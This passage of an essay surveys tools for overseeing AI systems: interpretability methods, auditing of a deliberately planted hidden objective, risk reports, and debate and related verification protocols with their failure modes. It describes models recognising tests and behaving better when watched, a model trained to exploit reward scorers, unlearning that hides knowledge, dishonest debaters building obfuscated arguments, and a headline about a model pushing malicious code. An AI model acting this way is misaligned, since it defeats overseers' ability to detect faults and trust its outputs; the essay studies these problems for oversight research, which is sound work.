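The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". So it was using the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

A second example shows a gap between a stated method and the real one. Asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95. Asked how, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph showed two calculations running side by side:

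```
rough size:   about 36 + about 60        -->  about 92
last digit:   ends in 6 + ends in 9      -->  ends in 5
together:                                     95
```

The model's explanation involves carrying a 1, which is a correct way to get 95 but not the method the model used. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition separately from learning to do it, by imitating explanations that people had written. Such a gap can therefore appear without any deception.

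The same "6 plus 9" feature was active in places where a reader would not expect addition. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. Even those explanations cover only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement model is an imperfect copy, and it reuses the original's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text each token draws on, without explaining them. An overseer who picked a prompt at random would probably not get an explanation as clear as the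 one in the Dallas and Texas example.

### Features or neurons

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a model to look at. For several years, most of them thought that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, an idea known as superposition. If that is right, reading single neurons is hopeless. The usual solution was a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the replacement model. It takes a list of numbers x from inside the model and approximates it as a sum

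x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed list of numbers that represents one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training reduces the error in this approximation while penalizing a large total of the f's, so most of them end up at zero. Researchers hope the few nonzero ones correspond to ideas a person can name.

Sparse autoencoders had disappointing test results in 2025. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team used them to detect harmful requests, they did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's internal numbers. The gap was especially large for kinds of request that were missing from the training data, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on more than 100 datasets and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoders. These results matter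 less to an overseer who doesn't know what to look for, because someone has to choose a probe's target in advance. But given how poorly sparse autoencoders detected known targets, overseers would need strong evidence before relying on them to find unknown ones.

Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with autoencoder features. They traced circuits directly on the neurons, so they did not need an imperfect copy of the model.

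Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader case that October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to establish the older view and now argues that researchers misread the evidence for it. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Other neurons seem to start with one meaning and build on it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

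Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations are treated as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that his estimate depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

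In November his colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the tested neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is fairly easy because random text rarely comes close to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, new text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

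In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

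*Media Monitor* also summarizes sceptical reactions to Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Both Hilton and Cammarata could be right, since a person can know what every word in a library means without having read the books.

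The amount of reading is a serious problem. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of each layer's 4,096 neurons for each token. At ten seconds per description, a person would need about 53 minutes to read what one layer did for one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold. People will therefore need AI systems to do most of the reading, and will have to check those systems' summaries.

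### Testing the microscope

People came to trust telescopes and thermometers because they gave correct results on known cases, agreed with independent instruments, responded properly to interventions and went through rounds of mutual correction. Researchers have begun to test interpretability methods in the same ways, with mixed results.

Researchers can test these tools on a model they have deliberately trained to have a hidden objective. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted the systems that score AI answers would reward, even when users didn't want it. They then asked four teams, who weren't told about this objective, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective within three days. The fourth team failed. It could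 only talk to the model, which is usually all that an overseer outside the company could do. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also used other methods, including searching the training data, so the result doesn't test interpretability alone.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a model before and after additional training that planted an unwanted behavior. The comparison helped an auditor identify the behavior. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The before-and-after comparison was possible because researchers had a copy of the model from just before they planted the behavior. They would have no equivalent copy for a fault that developed gradually over the whole of training.

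A good instrument should also show nothing when there is nothing to find. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested popular methods for highlighting the parts of an image that led a network to its answer. With some methods, the highlighted areas hardly changed when the team replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. These methods were mostly outlining edges in the image, which looked convincing because objects have edges.

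Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. When researchers trained them on language models with random weights, the usual summary scores were often close to those for trained models. One possible reason is that text itself has much structure. The word "Texas" enters a random network as the same list of numbers every time, so an autoencoder can find a clear "Texas" feature even though the network has learned nothing about Texas. Some features in trained models clearly come from learning, but the scores don't reliably identify them. Anyone who presents a readable feature as evidence about a model should therefore run the same analysis on an untrained copy.

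Independent confirmation is harder to get than it was for microscopes. Autoencoder features and neurons are two descriptions of the same internal numbers, and similar language models often write the labels for both. Chains of thought and behavioral tests are more independent sources. This is why the disagreement between the chain of thought and the attribution graph over 36 + 59 is informative. Similarly, if a neuron's description implies that the hospital's system favors the first scanner on the list, swapping the scanners' positions tests that.

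Interventions provide the best evidence so far. When researchers replaced a model's Texas features with California features, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which would be unlikely if the features were meaningless. But some interventions are unnaturally strong. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their normal level. An intervention that strong may make the model do things it would never do otherwise. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that their method guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

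The argument about neurons is a promising example of mutual correction. Cammarata's team had a tool that reported several unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. On closer inspection, the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. The researchers learned that the neuron was simpler than the tool had suggested, and they also found a limitation of the tool. Thermometers improved through many rounds of such correction over more than a century, while interpretability has had about a decade.

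### When the object changes

Developers change the models they observe, so when they train a model until a tool stops detecting a fault, they may have removed the fault or only the signs of it. Shone and Dunlap found a case of this in "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. The models did worse when asked about that knowledge, but most of the methods tested appeared to hide it instead of removing it.

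Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about why newer models did better in a safety evaluation. Their training may have improved, or they may have recognized the test, and researchers can't tell which from behavior alone. Interpretability can help because researchers can suppress the model's internal representations of being tested and rerun the test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehavior became somewhat more common.

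Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training improved the models or taught them to do well on the tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines such evidence to argue that misalignment that is severe, present in most situations and still unnoticed is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report gives four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of the models themselves. On its own, each argument makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if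 they would fail for different reasons. However, a model that recognizes tests could weaken more than one of them at once, and the report lists this awareness among its limitations.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

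Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. Even so, the review is a useful measure of the tools' progress. In October 2026, informed outsiders judging whether a leading company's models were safe relied more on what the models could not do than on anything researchers had learned about their reasoning. The argument from limited ability weakens as models become more capable, so evidence from inside the models will have to improve quickly to replace it.

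## Checking reasoning that cannot be put in a formal language

METR's reviewers had no theorem to check when they judged whether the risk from Anthropic's models was low. Experts have no agreed formal statement of "the risk is low", or of most of the research plans, policy advice and forecasts that overseers have to judge. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of checking research done by AI systems, with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by running code and physical experiments, and human judgment and the opinions of other models near the bottom. Of the 24 research systems it examines, 83% came with published code, but only 38% with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

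Some computer scientists hope that structured questioning can help people check such judgments, as proof assistants help them check mathematics. Their hope comes from a result showing that a weak checker can learn a surprising amount by asking the right questions.

### Checking by asking questions

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, whereas the verifier in an interactive proof asks the prover questions, some of them random, and reads only the replies. For example, suppose a powerful but untrusted prover claims that the four values of g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, where x and y are each 0 or 1, add up to 11.

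1. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of y, with x left open. The honest reply is 7x + 2. Setting x to 0 and then 1 gives 2 and 9, which add up to 11 as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 10. Since 7 × 10 + 2 = 72, the prover now has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 72.
3. The prover replies that g(10, y) = 21 + 30y. Setting y to 0 and then 1 gives 21 and 51, which add up to 72.
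4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 4. The prover's last formula gives 141. The verifier calculates g(10, 4) alone, also gets 141, and accepts.

If the prover had claimed 12, it would have had to send a different line in step 1, such as 8x + 2. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random x almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend, until the verifier's own calculation shows that the claim is false.

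Adding four numbers directly is easier than using this method, but the method saves the verifier work on larger formulas. A formula of this kind with 20 variables has 1,048,576 values to add, and the verifier needs only 20 rounds and one calculation. If the verifier chooses each random number from a million possibilities, a liar succeeds at most about once in 50,000 attempts.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a fast verifier can check by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A fast verifier can therefore check answers that would take an astronomically long time to find.

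This does not carry over to human judgment because of step 4, where the verifier needed the value of g at x = 10, although the original claim was only about 0 and 1. A formula has a value at 10. Suppose instead that x records whether a hospital's emergency plan includes a backup generator. An expert can judge the plan with or without the generator, but nobody can ask what the expert thinks when "includes a generator" equals 10.

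Computer scientists call a black box that answers questions an oracle, and say a result relativizes if it holds no matter how the oracle answers. Human judgment is an oracle in this sense, because nobody can write down a formula for it. So a result about checking has to relativize to apply to steps that only human judgment can settle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and Guan and colleagues cite proofs that no efficient method of questioning a single prover works for every oracle.

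### Debate over a million steps

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, avoids the problem by adding a second prover. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides between them.

Suppose a debater defends a conclusion that depends on 1,048,576 small steps all being right. She splits the steps into two halves and claims that both are sound. Her opponent picks the half he disputes, and she splits that one. After twenty splits a single step remains (2^20 = 1,048,576), and the judge checks only that step. If the conclusion is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake at every split, so an opponent who always picks such a half leads the judge to a mistake. If every step is right, the step the judge checks will be right whichever halves the opponent picks.

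The judge answers only real questions, so this result relativizes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. In its version of debate, one debater writes down the result of every step and the other names a step he claims is wrong. Naming one of 1,048,576 steps takes 20 bits. The judge then reads the result of that step and the two earlier results it depends on, at one bit each, for a total of 23 bits. Doubling the number of steps adds one bit.

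*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. An AI system proposes a large change to a program, and a second system reviews it. The reviewer says one function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single call to an outside library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. The judge can settle the argument by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

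This works only if the honest debater can find the mistake. The 23-bit result assumes debaters of unlimited ability, and real debaters sometimes know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Before Cole found its factors, 2^67 − 1 was a number of this kind, because Lucas's method indicated only that it was not prime. Suppose a dishonest debater in 1902 claims it is prime. If she is wrong, it has a factor no larger than its square root, about 12.1 billion. She splits the numbers up to 12.1 billion into 1,048,576 intervals by repeated halving, twenty times in all, and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor.

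Exactly one of those assertions is false. Her opponent trusts Lucas's method, so he knows that one is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, as Cole did. If he guesses at each division, he reaches the right interval about once in a million debates. Otherwise, the judge checks an interval, finds no factor in it and rules for the liar.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people can construct such "obfuscated arguments" about ordinary questions too. They ran debates between people on physics problems and found a fairly general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She supports this claim with another of the same kind, and so on. Before long she has either a true claim to defend or several false ones that would support almost anything,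 and she doesn't know which are false. Barnes and Christiano could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones are often long too, and a dishonest opponent can claim that an honest argument must have a flaw somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, one side says a flaw is unlikely, the other says it is likely, and neither can point to one. Checking steps at random helps little, because a judge who checks 1,000 of 1,048,576 steps has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw if there is only one.

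Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust arguments that are either small enough to search or robust enough to survive many mistakes. They believe that neither kind is available for many important decisions. An experienced engineer may be right to feel 90% sure that a design is safe, yet be unable to write out reasons that a layperson could check one by one. The engineer thinks with concepts learned over many years, which the written argument cannot use.

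### Asking for probabilities instead of a culprit

In reply, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then scores points only if she can pick a part and correctly say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

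In a simplified version with one round, suppose that Alice says 2^67 − 1 is prime and divides the possible factors into eight intervals. Bob knows that one interval contains a factor but not which one. He gives each of Alice's eight assertions a 7/8 chance of being true, and the claim as a whole no chance at all. Suppose Alice picks an assertion at random and says that 7/8 is too low. If the assertion is true, she gains 1/8, and if it is false, she loses 7/8. Her average gain is

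7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0

A flaw that Alice can't find therefore doesn't benefit her. If she knows where it is, Bob can find it too, because the theorem lets him consult copies of Alice and use somewhat more computing power than she does.

The guarantee for honest arguments assumes that an honest Alice can answer every part correctly and that her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ.

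Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be mistaken to cancel the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires all n steps to be right, ρ is n, so a chain of a million steps is extremely unstable. Repeatedly halving the chain does not fix this, because the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1) after d divisions. With ρ = 2 and d = 20, that is about one two-millionth, which would be very hard to detect in training.

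Bob can defeat an unstable argument even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they would rather reject a sound argument than accept an obfuscated one. Their first definition of stability introduced an error into their main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun later found and repaired.

### Rewinding the prover

Ordinary debate also assumes that one of the two AI systems is telling the truth. An overseer who suspects every available system can't rely on that. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, showed that a single untrusted prover is enough if the task is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments behind it change. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues made this much more efficient by saving the AI system's exact state and restoring it later, which people can't do with a human witness.

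In outline, the method is as follows:

1. The system works through the whole task and settles on an answer to each small judgment along the way.
2. The verifier saves the system in that state.
3. The verifier asks about one judgment, restores the saved state, and asks about another. The system can't fit its second answer to the first question, because it has no memory of that question.
4. The verifier uses such questions to check that the final result follows from the small judgments, and a person gives a verdict on a random sample of them.

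Barnes and Christiano had used a similar method against ambiguity. They kept a copy of a debater and later asked it what an early statement had meant.

A small random sample is enough when a few wrong judgments cannot change the result. Suppose that the result can be wrong only if more than 1% of the judgments are wrong. If the result is wrong, a person who checks 300 judgments at random will find a wrong one about 95% of the time, whether the task contains ten thousand judgments or ten billion. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, an image classifier took the place of the person. The verifier consulted it about 76 times, compared with up to 67 million times to do the whole task directly, and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong result. A simple calculation suggests that so few checks can achieve this only on tasks where the result would still be right with about 30%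 of the judgments wrong, and few real decisions can tolerate that many errors.

The method also fails if the system can keep notes somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind, such as a file on another computer.

Prover-estimator debate and rewinding both struggle with long chains of reasoning in which one mistake invalidates the conclusion. Proof assistants check such chains very well, but only when they are written in a formal language. Informal arguments that a single bad judgment can ruin therefore remain hard to check. Many safety assessments are arguments of this kind, since one overlooked hazard can matter more than everything the assessment gets right.

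### When the oracle is a person

In all of this theory, including *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the human judge is an oracle that correctly answers any small question. The protocols are designed only to ask it as few questions as possible. A study of research proposals shows that real experts are less reliable.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals that Claude had written. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, some of which came from misreading a proposal. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgments in which the researchers were strongly confident.

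Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models by keeping 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these judgments 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. Showing the two proposals in the opposite order changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

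With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model could not search the web. The labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

These figures matter for debate because a debate reduces a large question to a small one, and its verdict can't be more reliable than the judge's answer to the small question. If a judge is right 77% of the time, the debate is right at most 77% of the time. A majority vote of five such judges would be right about 92% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but people who trained together often make the same mistakes.

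### What judges do with a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people in five experiments. The questions covered scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. A comparison group talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

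| Aid | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with judges voting by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the improvements in the top and bottom rows were statistically significant. They are encouraging, particularly since the single adviser didn't help. But guessing would give 50%, so part of the rise from 41.3% could have come from people abandoning a wrong belief without finding the right one. After reading a debate, people still chose the false statement 42% of the time. The improvements are also measured against what people believed beforehand, and they might have done as well by using a search engine for the same few minutes.

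Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

Earlier results were mixed too. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports better results from having AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to a simple point the judge can verify.

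Written criticism is a simpler aid than debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which criticism by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the models sometimes invented flaws. The same paper describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger, as the fixed-limits view predicts. The overseers were AI models, however, so the result is only indirect evidence about people.

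### Persuasion

Judges also have to cope with AI systems that are more persuasive than expert human debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change people's views on British policy in text conversations. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the AI still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

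The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. So its advantage seems to have come largely from how much information it could produce, rather than from special insight into people.

This experiment was about opinions, so it can't show how often people would come to believe something false. People also heard only one side, as with the single adviser in Carro and colleagues' study. In a debate, an equally fluent opponent argues for the truth, which may be debate's main advantage in practice. Limiting the length of each reply is another simple protection, though a strict limit could keep out evidence that the judge needs. The debaters could put that evidence in a separate file, without commentary.

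### Correct until someone shows otherwise

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, doubt that better tools or formal proofs can solve the problem in general. People have to operate a tool properly, interpret its output and trust its design. Marro and colleagues expect that organizing all this checking will become too much for a person as solutions get longer. They object to formal proofs because many tasks are hard to formalize, specifications can be wrong, and people have to trust the AI when it writes a proof too long to read.

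Their last objection is mistaken, because independent checkers can test such a proof without anyone trusting its author, as they did with the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The other objections are sound, and they apply most strongly outside mathematics.

Their alternative is to treat an answer as correct until a critic produces a specific error, such as a counterexample or a failed test, that a judge can confirm from a short extract. Such an error is a witness, like Cole's factors, except that it shows an answer is wrong. To test this, they had eight AI models each write a question and answer in 44 areas of mathematics. A question counted only if its author's answer survived criticism from all the other models. The other models then answered it, and the author could accept each answer or point to an error. A panel of models ruled on the alleged errors, and people decided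 whenever the panel was not unanimous.

People had to settle only 61 disputes, while the final ranking of the models drew on 1,897 answers. The ranking was similar to the models' rankings on three mathematics competitions, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.85 (1 would mean the same order). It hardly changed when GPT-3.5, by far the weakest of the eight models, replaced the human judges.

That last result is less encouraging for weak overseers than it sounds, because the critics were nearly always right. The panel upheld 566 alleged errors in answers, rejected 10 and referred 44 to people. A judge who upheld every allegation without reading it would have changed at most 54 of the 1,897 outcomes. A good graduate student could also answer the sample questions that Marro and colleagues print, so the experiment did not test judges on mathematics they could not understand.

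Marro and colleagues acknowledge that surviving criticism doesn't prove an answer right, and obfuscated arguments are the hardest case for their method. A critic can refute the false claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime by giving its factors, but no critic could have done so before 1903, when they were found.

### An experiment that would separate the views

None of these studies follows the same kind of human judge through several generations of AI systems, which is what it would take to distinguish the missing-tools view from the fixed-limits view. The following design could do it:

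1. Collect questions that judges can't answer unaided but that have known answers. Some could come from drug trials and engineering tests with unpublished results, others from risk assessments in which specialists have planted a serious flaw. Someone outside the experiment keeps the answers.
2. Have an AI system write the most convincing case it can for a right answer to half the questions and a wrong answer to the rest. Some of the wrong cases should follow Barnes and Christiano's recipe.
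3. Assign judges at random to work with ordinary web search, with a single adviser, or with a new tool such as debate. Give every group the same time, and train some judges for weeks beforehand.
4. Record how often each group accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.
5. When a stronger AI system appears, have it write the cases while the tool stays the same. Then improve the tool with the stronger system's help and test again.

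The comparison within step 5 matters most. If the missing-tools view is right, each improvement to the tool should offset the stronger system's gain. If the fixed-limits view is right, each improvement should offset less than the one before, even when judges are well trained and have plenty of time. The experiment could also include questions with a machine-checked proof of part of the argument. Judges should keep rejecting errors in that part however strong the system becomes, if the certificate view is right.

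Researchers would need about 350 judgments of wrong answers in each group to tell a tool that lets through 30% of wrong answers from one that lets through 40%. They should also decide in advance what result would make the tool good enough to use. Cutting the share from 40% to 30% would be a real advance, but no hospital should rely on such a tool to approve treatments.

The remaining difficulty is that somebody has to know the answers, so the questions can't be entirely beyond human reach. Lagalla raised the same doubt about the telescope when he accepted what it showed in Rome but not what it showed on the Moon. Experimenters can borrow Magnus's reply about microscopes and arrange the questions in a series, from ones the judges can almost answer unaided to ones that took a large team of specialists years to settle. If judges reject wrong answers equally well throughout the series, overseers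 have some reason to trust the tool on questions slightly harder than the last ones tested. If performance drops partway, they know roughly where to stop relying on the tool.
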